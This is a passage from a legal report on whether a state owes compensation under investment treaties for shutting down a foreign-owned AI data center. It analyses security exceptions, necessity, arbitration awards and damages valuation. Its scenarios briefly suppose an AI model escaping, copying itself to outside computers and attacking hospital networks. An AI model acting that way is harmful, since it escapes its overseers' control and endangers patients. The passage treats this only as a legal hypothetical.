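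In mid-2010, newspapers suggested that Devas had obtained the spectrum too cheaply. Indian officials, already worried about a scandal over mobile phone licenses, began looking for a way out of the contract. A government lawyer advised that a cabinet-level policy decision would let Antrix end the contract on the ground that events were beyond its control. In February 2011 the Cabinet Committee on Security annulled the deal, citing the needs of defense, paramilitary forces, railways, other public utilities and society in general.

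#### CC/Devas v. India

Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under a treaty that let India take any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's 2016 *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* held that India did not have to prove the annulment was necessary. It also said that an investor who challenges a national security decision faces a heavy burden of proof and might have to show, for example, that the state acted in bad faith.

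India had good evidence that its armed forces had wanted S-band spectrum for years. Their requests came to 107.5 MHz by 2022, more than Devas had. But the government also wanted spectrum for tracking trains, and an official testified that "societal needs" included remote teaching and crop forecasting. The tribunal did not accept these civilian uses as essential security interests.

A majority therefore split the spectrum, estimating that a reasonable allocation for security would not exceed 60 percent. India owed nothing for that part, but the remaining 40 percent was subject to the treaty's rules on expropriation, as IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) explains. The percentages were a rough judgment, because India had still not assigned specific frequencies to the military. One arbitrator, David Haigh, dissented, arguing that India could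 not have directed its decision at security when it had not yet decided what to do with the spectrum.

#### Deutsche Telekom v. India

Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, brought its claim under the Germany–India treaty, which permitted restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. In December 2017 its tribunal rejected India's defense completely.

These arbitrators also accepted that military needs were essential security interests and did not require India to show it had no other option. They asked whether India had aimed the annulment principally at security, whether security objectively required it, and whether India had reasonable alternatives. IISD notes that the government took the spectrum from Devas without allocating it to the military. Ministries then argued for almost four years about who should have it. At the 2009 meeting that India relied on most, the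 armed forces had agreed to look for other ways to meet their needs.

India failed to have the award set aside, according to LALIVE's *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2025). The two tribunals disagreed, but both rejected the security defense at least in part (American Society of International Law, 2024).

The stricter wording of the German treaty explains some of the difference. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal also had unredacted documents that the other tribunal may not have seen. But Haigh would have rejected the defense even under the looser Mauritian wording, so the result also depended on how each arbitrator read the evidence.

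#### What this means for an AI shutdown

State C should be able to show that it closed the data center for security reasons and that its later conduct was consistent with them. Its defense would be much weaker if it gave the site's electricity to a steel plant, or let a domestic laboratory use the chips for the same kind of training.

The danger would also have to be serious enough. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal limited essential security to interests at the core of a state's security, not public interests in general. An AI system that could disable a power grid or help someone make a biological weapon should qualify, but job losses and high electricity prices should not. White & Case's examples of AI security risks are mostly about politically biased output, military use and foreign governments obtaining data. A shutdown to prevent an accident would be a less familiar case, although tribunals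 have accepted that a threat to security can come from inside a country.

### Exceptions for health, safety and the environment

Some treaties, including many of Canada's, contain a general exception modeled on WTO rules, like the clause on life, health and natural resources that Colombia invoked in *Eco Oro*. Some use the WTO's version for trade in services, which also covers public order and the enforcement of safety laws. The general exceptions in the Korea–US agreement apply to its trade chapters but not its investment chapter, so Korea could not use them against a data center owner's claim.

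The state has to show that its measure serves one of the listed aims and is necessary to achieve it. The measure must also avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism. If State C closed a foreign data center over a dangerous model but let a local company run the same model, the exception would probably not apply.

In WTO law, a measure can be "necessary" without being indispensable. Panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive option was reasonably available. In the *Asbestos* case (2001), Canada argued that France could have controlled the use of asbestos instead of banning it. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that France was entitled to choose its own level of protection, and that controlled use would not have achieved it. It added that a government need not put a number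 on the risk and may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

This reasoning would help State C if experts disagreed about the danger of a large training run. However, *Asbestos* was a trade case, and scientists had already established that asbestos causes cancer.

#### Does the state still have to pay?

Lawyers disagree about whether State C would still owe the owner compensation if the shutdown order met every condition of the general exception. The tribunal in *Bear Creek v. Peru* thought that a general exception did not remove the duty to pay for expropriation, and the majority in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* took the same view of compensation for unfair treatment.

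Investors argue that a duty to pay compensation leaves a state free to act. They add that expropriation always requires a public purpose, and the state still has to pay. If a health purpose canceled the payment, the rule would protect owners much less than it appears to. If closing one data center makes everyone in State C safer, fairness arguably also requires taxpayers to share the cost with its owner.

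States argue that they owe no compensation for a measure covered by an exception, because the measure does not breach the treaty. They note that exception clauses usually begin with "nothing in this agreement", and they read this phrase as including the articles on compensation. They also point to the WTO, where a measure covered by the exception is lawful. Investors can answer that WTO members do not normally pay damages for past losses, so the drafters of the WTO clause had no reason to consider whether compensation is owed when the exception applies.

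The states' best argument is that their opponents' reading gives the exception almost no effect. The usual remedy is money anyway, so a clause that only lets the state keep its law adds little. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal assumed that a successful *security* defense would remove even the duty to pay for expropriation, though the treaty's security clause did not mention compensation. The states' position seems stronger, but given the rulings against it, State C could not count on winning with it.

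### Necessity and Argentina's crisis

Customary law lets a state break an obligation in an extreme emergency. Under the standard version of the rule, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the state must meet several conditions:

- A grave and imminent peril threatens one of its essential interests.
- Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest.
- The breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community.
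- The state did not itself contribute to the emergency, which in practice means a substantial contribution.
- The obligation does not rule out the defense.

Argentina raised this defense after its economy collapsed. The peso had been fixed at one US dollar for a decade. In late 2001 people rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week and restricted transfers abroad. Rioting spread, 28 people died and the president resigned. In early 2002 Argentina abandoned the fixed exchange rate, converted dollar contracts into pesos and froze utility prices. By June a dollar cost almost four pesos.

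Many foreign investors sued Argentina over its response to its economic crisis. Argentina relied on the US–Argentina treaty's exception for measures "necessary" for public order or essential security, and on the necessity defense in customary international law. Three tribunals applied the treaty to the same crisis and reached different results.

| Case | Investor | Decision on the defense | Compensation |
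|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | Shareholder in a gas pipeline company | Rejected | $133.2 million |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Shareholder in gas distributors | Accepted for about 17 months | $57.4 million, excluding losses in those months |
| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Owner of an insurer | Accepted for almost everything | $2.8 million |

The *CMS* tribunal concluded that Argentina had other ways to respond to the crisis and that its policies had contributed substantially to it. In effect, the tribunal read the customary-law conditions for necessity into the treaty's exception. In 2007 an annulment committee called this a mistake, because the exception determines whether the state has broken the treaty at all, while necessity excuses a breach. But the committee had no power to annul the award for such an error, so Argentina still owed the money.

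The *LG&E* tribunal, which shared an arbitrator with *CMS*, thought Argentina had no choice but to act. It excused the state from liability between December 1, 2001 and April 26, 2003, and made the investors bear their own losses for that period.

The *Continental Casualty* tribunal went further in the state's favor. The American company's Argentine subsidiary had moved 92 percent of its portfolio into dollar assets to protect itself, and the government converted much of this into pesos. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2018) explains that the tribunal interpreted "necessary" using WTO law instead of the strict customary test. The tribunal accepted nearly all of Argentina's measures, but IISD reports that it awarded $2.8 million over the later restructuring of some treasury bills, when the worst of the crisis was over. IISD also reports that British Gas won $185 million from Argentina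 despite a plea of necessity.

A treaty exception is therefore much more useful to a state than customary necessity. The customary rule also leaves open whether a state that proves necessity must still pay for the losses it caused. The *CMS* tribunal thought it must, but the *LG&E* tribunal disagreed.

### Can an AI catastrophe be a "grave and imminent peril"?

A disaster that could kill thousands of people is clearly grave. It is less clear whether it is imminent, and how likely it has to be to qualify.

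In the leading case on necessity, Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a dam project on the Danube, but suspended work in 1989 because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the river's wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. It rejected Hungary's defense because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them, such as treating the water.

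The necessity rule's drafters thought the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril, not merely show that it is possible. They did not require complete scientific certainty, so some uncertainty about the future may remain.

State C could argue that a peril is by definition something that may not happen. If engineers believed that a dam had a 1 percent chance of bursting tonight, the government would evacuate the valley. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills a million people means an average of 10,000 deaths. Requiring certainty could also make the defense worthless, since officials might become certain only once they could no longer stop the system. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal similarly said of the treaty's exception that a state need not wait for total collapse, because by then it might have nothing left to protect.

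The owner would answer that nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to calculate their frequency. Engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with others that have failed, whereas a 1 percent estimate for AI may be little more than one expert's judgment. If such estimates were enough, a government could escape many treaty obligations by naming a sufficiently terrible disaster.

The owner has the stronger case if State C relies only on general forecasts, because experts who disagree by decades about when dangerous AI might arrive can hardly show that the peril is imminent. But they might agree about a particular emergency. If a model in the data center were copying itself to outside computers and attacking hospitals, officials would not need long-term forecasts to justify switching it off. After the Hugging Face break-in, an emergency that starts with a model entering outside systems is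 not purely hypothetical.

State C would still have to show that a shutdown was the only way to stop the attack. Cutting the data center's internet connection or deleting the model might be enough, unless copies were hidden throughout the site. If the danger were more general, the owner could also argue that closing one data center achieves little if companies in other countries continue the same training.

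State C could also lose the defense if it contributed to the emergency. Welcoming the data center probably would not be enough, but the owner would have a much better argument if State C's inspectors had reported the model's behavior months earlier and the ministry had done nothing.

### If the order implements an international AI agreement

No international agreement in force requires states to limit AI training or close data centers. If State C joined such an agreement and closed the owner's site to comply, the effect on the owner's claim would depend partly on whether the owner's home state had also joined.

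#### The home state has joined

When two states are parties to both an investment treaty and an AI agreement, the later one normally prevails where the two are incompatible. But an investment treaty usually lets a state close a business if it compensates the owner, so State C could comply with both by closing the data center and paying compensation. To avoid this result, the AI agreement would need to clearly limit investors' rights to compensation.

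*S.D. Myers v. Canada* shows how narrow this defense can be. Canada defended its ban on waste exports partly by citing the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. NAFTA gave that convention priority over its own rules, but only once all three NAFTA countries had joined, and the United States had not. The tribunal added that even if the United States had joined, Canada would have had to comply with the convention in the way that conflicted least with NAFTA. If an AI agreement merely required State C to control large training runs, a tribunal might similarly ask why State C did not choose a training limit.

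Even if the agreement did not cancel compensation, it would still help State C. When tribunals interpret an investment treaty, they can use other rules that bind both states, and an owner would find it hard to argue that a policy was arbitrary when its own government had agreed to it.

If the holding company in State B brings the claim, it would make little difference that State A had helped write the AI agreement.

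#### The home state has not joined

Two states cannot reduce a third state's treaty rights without its consent. If State B stays out of the AI agreement, State C still owes State B's investors everything it promised them in the investment treaty. State C could cite the AI agreement as evidence of a genuine safety purpose, but not as a reason to ignore the investment treaty.

In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), Costa Rica had taken American-owned land for a national park. The tribunal held that an international duty to protect the environment did not change the compensation Costa Rica owed. The case involved a direct taking, however, whereas State C might argue that a shutdown is regulation.

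An agreement can still reduce what the investor recovers. In *SPP v. Egypt* (1992), a Hong Kong company had planned a tourist village near the pyramids, and Egypt canceled the project to protect antiquities. The tribunal ordered compensation but excluded profits from after 1979, when the area received protection under the World Heritage Convention, because building there would then have broken international law. It did so even though Britain, which governed Hong Kong at the time, did not join the convention until 1984. A tribunal might likewise exclude profits from training that an AI agreement had made unlawful in State C.

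#### A binding Security Council decision

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, so it could bind State B even if State B had not joined an AI agreement. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. This applies to the Council's binding decisions but not to its recommendations. Some investment treaties also make an exception for such obligations. The exception in the US–Argentina treaty also covers a state's obligations to maintain international peace and security, which a protocol limits to obligations under the Charter.

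State C's defense would still depend partly on the wording of the decision. If the Council ordered states to close a named data center, State C could not be liable for obeying. The owner could argue that compensation was still due, since paying it would not conflict with the order. The Council could prevent this argument by expressly barring claims. In 1991 it told all states to ensure that Iraq's government and people could not claim over contracts that the Council's sanctions had disrupted. If the decision only required states to prevent dangerous training, State C would have chosen the shutdown itself and would have a weaker defense. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto such a decision.

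### Applying the defenses to the shutdown order

State C might order the shutdown in two different situations. In the first, a tenant's model escapes and starts attacking hospital networks, and State C closes the data center for 18 months. In the second, nothing has gone wrong, but a majority of an expert panel warns that training at this scale could cause a catastrophe within ten years. State C closes the data center permanently. The table gives rough estimates, assuming that the order would otherwise break the treaty.

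| Defense | 18-month closure after an attack | Permanent closure as a precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Security clause like the one in the Korea–US agreement | Almost certain to succeed | Almost certain to succeed |
| Security clause that requires necessity | Good at first, weaker once the attack is over | Doubtful if a training limit would work |
| General exception for life and health | Good, but State C may still have to pay | Possible, but State C may still have to pay |
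| Customary necessity | Possible while the attack lasts | Very unlikely |
| AI agreement that State B has joined | Strong only if it requires closure and limits compensation | The same |
| AI agreement that State B has not joined | Not a defense | Not a defense |
| Binding Security Council decision | Strong if it requires closure, strongest if it bars claims | The same |

A defense may cover only part of the loss. Suppose technicians remove the escaped model and secure the data center within six months, but State C keeps it closed for the full 18. On the reasoning in *LG&E*, the owner would bear the $1.5 billion it lost in the first six months. State C could be liable for the other $3 billion.

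The precautionary closure would cost the owner five times as much a year as a training limit, so State C would have to explain why it needed the harsher measure. It might show that tenants could easily disguise training as other work, or that the finished models were dangerous to run. If it could show neither, a tribunal following *Deutsche Telekom* would probably reject the security defense entirely. A tribunal following *CC/Devas* might accept the defense for the training business but hold State C liable for closing the rest of the business, which would have earned the owner $2.4 billion a year.

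## Compensation: how it is calculated and what ordered closures have cost

If State C's defenses fail, the tribunal must calculate the owner's loss, and arbitrators have a lot of freedom in how they do it. Shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won about $50 billion from investment tribunals after Russia broke the company up. UNCTAD's *Compensation and Damages in Investor-State Dispute Settlement Proceedings* (2024) points out that the European Court of Human Rights applied the same principle of compensation and ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion.

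### Full reparation and fair market value

Expropriation clauses usually set compensation at *fair market value*, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The valuation date is normally just before the state took the property or its plan to do so became public, so that the state cannot benefit from a price drop it caused.

Older treaties rarely explain how to compensate for other breaches. Tribunals therefore use the customary rule of *full reparation*, which comes from a 1928 judgment about a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów that Poland had taken over. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of its illegal act. A tribunal has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the breach.

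The owner cannot recover losses it would have suffered anyway, which is why Eco Oro won no damages. The owner must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss, such as renting idle machines to other customers. If its conduct contributed to the loss, the tribunal should reduce the award.

UNCTAD criticizes tribunals for often using the full market value even when the breach fell short of expropriation, as in *CMS v. Argentina*. If State C had good grounds to close the data center but never let the owner respond, paying the owner the whole value of its business would leave the owner better off than a fair hearing would have.

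#### Future income or past spending

Experts on the two sides often disagree about whether to value a business by its future income or by what the investor spent. In the first method, *discounted cash flow* (DCF), the expert estimates how much cash the business will bring in each year, then reduces each amount because money due later is worth less than money today and might never arrive. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $3 billion is worth $2.73 billion now if it is due in one year and $2.05 billion if it is due in four.

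A tribunal that prefers to base compensation on past spending can add up what the investor paid (its *sunk costs*) or take what the assets cost and subtract depreciation for age (their *book value*). Sometimes it can instead use the price that buyers recently paid for the same business or a similar one.

DCF usually suits an established business better than a new one. In *Rusoro v. Venezuela* (2016), a dispute over gold mines, the tribunal listed the conditions under which the method works properly, including a record of financial results, reliable forecasts, reasonably certain prices and secure financing. Regulation should also be light, or at least predictable enough to estimate its effect on future income. It declined to use DCF for Rusoro, partly because Venezuela had been tightening its control of the gold sector.

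State C could make the same argument about AI. The owner in the worked example has only two years of results, prices for computing power change quickly, and new limits on training are a real possibility. But if tenants had signed fixed-price leases for the next four years, much of the owner's income would be easy to predict.

### Tethyan v. Pakistan

Reko Diq, in the Pakistani province of Balochistan, is one of the world's largest undeveloped copper and gold deposits. Tethyan Copper Company, an Australian-registered joint venture between Barrick Gold and Antofagasta, held 75 percent of the project and spent more than $240 million exploring it. In 2011 the province refused to give the company a mining lease.

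IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET, expropriation and non-impairment obligations* (2019) explains that officials, including Pakistan's president and prime minister, had assured the company that it would be able to mine. The tribunal also found evidence that the government planned to build its own mine there. In 2019 it awarded the company $4.087 billion in damages, $1.753 billion in interest and nearly $62 million in costs, according to the company's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton (2019). The $5.9 billion total was about as much as Pakistan had just arranged to borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

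In the award published by italaw, the tribunal first asked whether the mine, which no one had built, would have opened and made a profit if Pakistan had granted the lease. It then asked whether it could estimate those profits with reasonable confidence. It answered yes to both because the company had completed a detailed feasibility study and its two owners were experienced miners willing to invest much more.

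The company's expert put the loss at $8.49 billion. The tribunal deducted $1.84 billion for project risks that Pakistan had cited, and another $2.56 billion mainly because metal and oil prices were uncertain over the mine's expected 56-year life. That left $4.087 billion.

#### The discount rate

An ordinary DCF calculation uses one discount rate to account for both delay and risk. The expert in *Tethyan* used a "modern" version, which first reduces each year's income for risk and then discounts it at a nearly risk-free rate, in this case about 3 percent. A dollar earned in year 56 is worth about 19 cents today at 3 percent, but half a cent at 10 percent. The lower rate is reasonable if the expert has already allowed for all the risks, but any risk left out has a large effect on the result.

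Valuation specialists writing in Mondaq (2023) note that the modern method is hard to apply and that buyers and sellers do not seem to use it much, which is a serious objection if the aim is to estimate a market price. The company's own 2010 study had valued the whole project at only $1.2 billion, using a 10 percent rate. The company replied that such studies are deliberately cautious and that metal prices had since risen.

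#### Was the award too high?

Clara López, a law lecturer at King's College London, argues in IISD's *Dealing with Uncertainty* that the tribunal awarded compensation for a mine when the company had only an exploration project. Very few mineral discoveries become mines, and this project still lacked environmental approval, land and construction permits. In her view, no one can calculate meaningful probabilities for a project at that stage. She adds that a company has good reason to choose a cautious discount rate when deciding whether to invest, but not when claiming damages.

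López prefers to base compensation on what the investor spent or what a buyer recently paid. Her example is *Bear Creek v. Peru*, where the arbitrators used the company's spending because local opposition made it doubtful that the mine would ever open.

Pakistan's expert proposed something similar. He started from the price that Antofagasta and Barrick paid to buy into the project in 2006 and arrived at no more than $149 million. The tribunal rejected this because he added almost no value for what the company had learned since then about the size of the deposit and how to mine it. Repaying only costs can be unfair in a business where most projects fail, because the investor bears the losses from its failed projects and is denied the profit from its rare success.

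López is still right that the award rested on many guesses. The tribunal deducted more than half of the expert's figure, which suggests that discounted cash flow analysis gives only a rough estimate of what an unbuilt mine is worth.

Pakistan never paid the full amount. In December 2022 the parties restarted the project under a new ownership structure, and the company gave up its claims (Antofagasta 2022). Barrick kept half of the project, and Pakistani state-owned companies bought a share. Antofagasta left and was due to receive $945 million, according to AJ Bell's *Antofagasta exits Reko Diq as Barrick Gold updates plans for project*.

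*Tethyan* matters most to data center owners that plan to expand, because they might claim the profits of halls they have not yet built as well as those already running. An owner could rely on *Tethyan* if it had financing, a power connection and signed tenants for a new hall. State C could cite *Bear Creek* against an owner that had only a drawing and a building permit.

### What the worked example is worth

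Suppose the chips in the $10 billion data center have a useful life of six years, so they have four left when State C acts. The owner receives $3 billion at the end of each year, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the valuation excludes anything after year four. The four payments are worth $2.73 billion, $2.48 billion, $2.25 billion and $2.05 billion today, so the business is worth about $9.5 billion.

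Book value gives a lower figure of $7.6 billion. The chips cost $6 billion and are two years into a six-year life, which leaves $4 billion. The site cost $4 billion and should last 20 years, which leaves $3.6 billion. Refunding the original $10 billion would be generous, since the owner has already collected $6 billion in cash flow and used the chips for two years.

The DCF figure leaves out any value from the site after year four, when the owner would still have a building and a power connection and could install new chips. A tribunal might add some value for this, but it would have to subtract the cost of the chips.

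The four measures would cause these losses under the basic assumptions:

- **Inspection rule.** The owner loses $60 million a year, worth about $0.2 billion today.
- **Training limit.** It loses $600 million a year, worth $1.9 billion.
- **Shutdown for 18 months.** It loses $3 billion in the first year and $1.5 billion in the second, together worth $4.0 billion.
- **Permanent shutdown.** It loses the whole $9.5 billion but sells the chips for $3 billion, so its net loss is $6.5 billion.

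If the tribunal used book value for the permanent shutdown, it would award the owner $4.6 billion after deducting the proceeds from selling the chips. The award would be lower under either method if the owner could also sell the site.

#### Older chips and future rules

State C could argue that the basic assumptions favor the owner too much, because aging chips earn less each year. It could also argue that it would probably have restricted training anyway, in a way that complied with the treaty.

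The table shows the effect of each argument separately. The second column of figures assumes that the data center's income falls by 20 percent a year after the first year, and that the chips would resell for only $2 billion. The third assumes steady income, but a 50 percent chance that State C would have introduced a lawful training limit from the second year onward.

| Measure | Basic estimate | Faster obsolescence | Likely lawful training limit |
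|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rule | $190 million | $144 million | $177 million |
| Training limit | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Shutdown for 18 months | $4.0 billion | $3.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Permanent shutdown | $6.5 billion | $5.2 billion | $5.8 billion |

Faster obsolescence makes little difference to compensation for the 18-month shutdown because most of the loss comes in the first year, when the chips still earn their full price. The likely future rule matters most for the training limit. If State C could prove that it would certainly have introduced a lawful limit after one year, the owner would recover only the first year's loss, about $545 million.

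State C would need evidence for this, such as a bill already moving through parliament or a safety agreement it had signed. A tribunal should not deduct anything for the risk of the unlawful measure itself. Otherwise, State C would pay less because it had threatened to break the treaty.

The discount rate matters much less here than it did in *Tethyan*, because the chips last only four more years. Raising it from 10 to 15 percent would reduce the value of the business from $9.5 billion to $8.6 billion. The experts would probably argue more about future rental prices.

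#### Interest

Interest can add a great deal to an award. UNCTAD found that, in awards from 2023, one tribunal applied pre-award interest of 1.3 percent against Spain and another applied 10.25 percent against Tanzania. Suppose a tribunal takes five years to award the owner $6.5 billion for a permanent shutdown. Simple interest at 1.3 percent would add about $0.4 billion, while interest at 10.25 percent, compounded annually, would add $4.1 billion.

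### Three ordered closures

Disputes over power plants and oil fields are the best evidence of what investors have received after a government closed a business or stopped it from opening.

| Measure | Notice | Compensation offered | Result for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of Vattenfall's two German nuclear plants | A few months | None at first, then up to €1 billion for all affected companies | €1.425 billion in a settlement |
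| Dutch ban on coal power, affecting RWE and Uniper | Ten years | None for their newest plants | Nothing from their treaty claims, which both withdrew |
| Italian ban on drilling near the coast, affecting Rockhopper | Almost none | None | An award of about €190 million, later annulled; new case pending |

#### Vattenfall v. Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany permanently closed eight reactors that summer and scheduled the rest to close in stages, the last in 2022. Two of the eight belonged largely to Vattenfall. Technical problems had kept both out of service for most of the previous four years, so they were not typical of a profitable business.

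The 2011 law offered no compensation. Companies could move their unused production allowances to plants that were still running, but Vattenfall's own plants did not have enough capacity. Germany's Constitutional Court confirmed twice that this put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors, according to Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*.

The court's first ruling, in 2016, forced the government to change the law. In 2018 Germany agreed to pay up to €1 billion, but companies would not have learned the exact amount until 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The court found this arrangement inadequate in 2020, and the government settled with all four nuclear companies in March 2021.

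Vattenfall received about a third of what it had sought in its treaty case, which was €4.3 billion according to Quinn Emanuel or €4.7 billion according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. Clean Energy Wire reported that the settlement covered electricity the companies could no longer produce and investments they had made before the 2011 decision.

The treaty claim was not the only reason Germany paid. The three German companies, RWE, EnBW and E.ON, had no treaty case against their own government, yet together they received about €1 billion because of the rulings under the German constitution. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that Germany still paid Vattenfall far too much. He thinks the company could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won, because investors usually inflate their claims. If he is right, Germany gained little by settling other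 than ending the dispute.

#### RWE and Uniper v. the Netherlands

In December 2019 the Netherlands banned burning coal to generate electricity. The newest plants could keep burning coal until the end of 2029, and their owners could convert them to other fuels, such as biomass. RWE and Uniper, two German energy companies, had opened large coal plants there only a few years earlier. The government offered no compensation because it considered the ten-year transition sufficient.

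Vattenfall had to close Hemweg, an older coal plant in Amsterdam, at the end of 2019 with less than a year's notice. The Dutch government paid it €52.5 million in compensation.

RWE brought an ICSID claim for €1.4 billion in February 2021, and Uniper filed its own two months later. Both also sued in the Dutch courts. In November 2022 a court in The Hague rejected the Dutch claims, finding that the companies should have foreseen government action to cut carbon emissions and that the transition period gave them time to limit their losses.

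No investment tribunal ruled on the coal ban. Uniper agreed to drop its treaty case as a condition of a German government rescue during the 2022 energy crisis. In July 2023 Germany's highest civil court ruled that EU investors could not bring ICSID claims against EU states, and RWE withdrew its case later that year. The Dutch court's reasoning supports the view that ten years' notice defeats a treaty claim, but the withdrawn cases do not prove it.

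Ten years is longer than AI chips normally remain useful. In the worked example, even four years' notice of a permanent shutdown would let the owner use its chips for their full remaining life. Two years' notice would let it earn $5.2 billion of the $9.5 billion. An owner could still claim compensation for the site. A government facing an immediate danger also could not wait years before ordering a shutdown.

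#### Rockhopper v. Italy

Rockhopper, a British oil company, wanted to develop the Ombrina Mare oil field in the Adriatic Sea, off the coast of Abruzzo. In December 2015 Italy's parliament banned new oil and gas projects within 12 nautical miles of the coast, effective January 1. Italy then refused the company a production concession and offered no compensation. The project had already completed all the required technical and environmental authorizations, according to Offshore Engineer's *Oil Firm Rockhopper 'Disappointed, But Not Surprised'* (2022).

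In August 2022 an ICSID tribunal unanimously found that Italy had expropriated Rockhopper's investment and awarded the company about €190 million. The arbitrators did not decide whether Italy had also treated Rockhopper unfairly, because they thought the expropriation finding was enough (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). As in *Tethyan*, they based the value on estimated future income from a project that had never operated.

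A committee annulled the whole award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed that Italy had prosecuted him in the 1980s, according to Mealey's *ICSID Committee Annuls 190M Euro Award Against Italy For Arbitrator's Nondisclosure* (2025). The committee considered this enough to raise doubts about the tribunal's independence. It did not decide whether the ban was expropriation or whether the damages were too high.

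The insurance Rockhopper bought against annulment in October 2024 entitled it to €31 million. It has started a new ICSID case over the same ban (IISD, *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment*, 2026). Meg Kinnear, a former secretary-general of ICSID, chairs the new tribunal (IISD, *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*, 2026). More than ten years after the ban, neither side knows whether Italy owes anything.

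The case could matter to an AI developer or compute owner that has most of its permits when a government bans its project. The new tribunal may have to decide how much a nearly approved project is worth and whether the investor should have expected the final permission.

### Legal costs and the chances of winning

A state spends about $5.7 million on lawyers and tribunal fees in an average case, according to a study cited by UNCTAD. It may recover some of this if it wins. If it loses, it may also have to pay the investor's costs, which can be far higher in a large dispute like *Tethyan*.

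States have won about 38 percent of concluded treaty cases and investors about 29 percent. The rest mostly ended in settlements or without a decision. Investors that won received, on average, about 35 percent of what they sought. Awards between 2014 and 2023 averaged about $250 million before interest, excluding the Yukos cases, and about one in twenty reached $1 billion. Compensation of $6.5 billion for a permanent shutdown would therefore be among the largest ever.

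These averages give a very rough idea of what a claim might be worth. If an owner sought $6.5 billion and had a 29 percent chance of winning 35 percent of it, its expected award would be about $660 million. For the inspection rule, the same calculation gives $19 million. An owner would have reason to hesitate before bringing a claim over inspections, since it would have to pay millions in legal fees and damage its relationship with its regulator.

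But the calculation leaves out settlements, which can be large, as Vattenfall's was. Past cases are also a poor guide to an AI case because they include weak claims, unusual treaties and cases that failed on jurisdiction.

If State C closed several foreign-owned data centers under one law, each owner could bring its own claim. By the end of 2023, investors had won 27 of the 51 cases over Spain's renewable energy cuts and been awarded about $1.7 billion in total, according to UNCTAD.

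### Collecting the money

Most states that lose these cases eventually pay or settle. The Czech Republic paid a foreign broadcasting investor $355 million, although the award reportedly strained its budget. Hungary promptly paid $76.2 million in a dispute over Budapest's airport. A state that refuses to pay owes more interest each year and may find it harder to borrow or attract investors.

States that investors frequently sue have a worse record of paying awards. Quinn Emanuel cites a study of these states that ranked Venezuela, Spain, Russia and Ukraine as the least compliant. The number of unpaid awards and the total amount owed both nearly doubled within a year.

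Even after a court recognizes an award, the investor may still have to seize state property to collect the money. Investors can generally seize property that a state uses for business, but not embassies, military equipment or other property with a public function. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman, won an award against Russia in 1998 and spent more than a decade pursuing Russian property in several countries, but recovered only part of what he was owed.

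An owner with an award against a state usually can't seize property held by a state-owned company either, because the company is legally separate from the state. But in 2018 a US court let Crystallex, a Canadian gold company with an award against Venezuela, pursue shares held by the country's state oil company, because the government controlled that company so closely. An owner with an award against a Gulf state might try a similar argument to reach the assets of the state's sovereign wealth fund, but it would need strong evidence that the state controlled the fund that closely.

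#### Spain's unpaid awards

Spain can afford to pay, so its refusal is mainly a legal and political choice, explained partly by EU law. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying the award in *Antin v. Spain* would be illegal state aid and told Spain not to pay it. Paying would therefore break EU law, and investors have turned to courts in Australia, Britain and the United States.

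They have had some success. A federal judge in Washington entered judgment against Spain for more than €106 million ($121 million), according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. The original investor was Tokyo-based Eurus Energy, so the usual EU objection to claims by one member state's investors against another did not apply. A non-European owner of a Spanish data center could therefore also have to wait years to be paid.

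The judgment was in favor of Blasket Renewable Investments, which has taken over the Eurus claim. A compute owner with an unpaid award could likewise sell it to a firm willing to pursue the state's assets. The owner would get some cash sooner, but the buyer would expect a discount for the cost of collecting and the risk of never being paid.

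## Evidence on regulatory chill

The owner in the worked example could influence State C's policy without filing a claim if officials drop a shutdown power for fear of the cost. The evidence that this fear delays particular rules is much stronger than the evidence that it makes states regulate less overall.

Regulatory chill can take several forms. State C's officials might never draft a training limit because they assume that a rule so costly to foreign owners would lead to a claim. Researchers call this *anticipatory chill*. *Response chill* occurs if officials publish a draft and then exempt existing data centers after a letter from the owner's lawyers. They might also shelve the draft until a tribunal has ruled on another country's training limit, which the political scientist Kyla Tienhaara calls *cross-border chill*.

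Caution about treaties is sometimes desirable. If a government lawyer has part of a draft rule removed because it burdens foreign companies for no good reason, the treaty has worked as its signatories intended. *Regulatory Chill* (Kelsey, 2018) quotes an expert witness for New Zealand's government who described such caution as "prudent decisions based on risk assessment". The concern is that the threat of a claim will stop a state from adopting rules it is entitled to adopt.

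### Why a missing rule is hard to study

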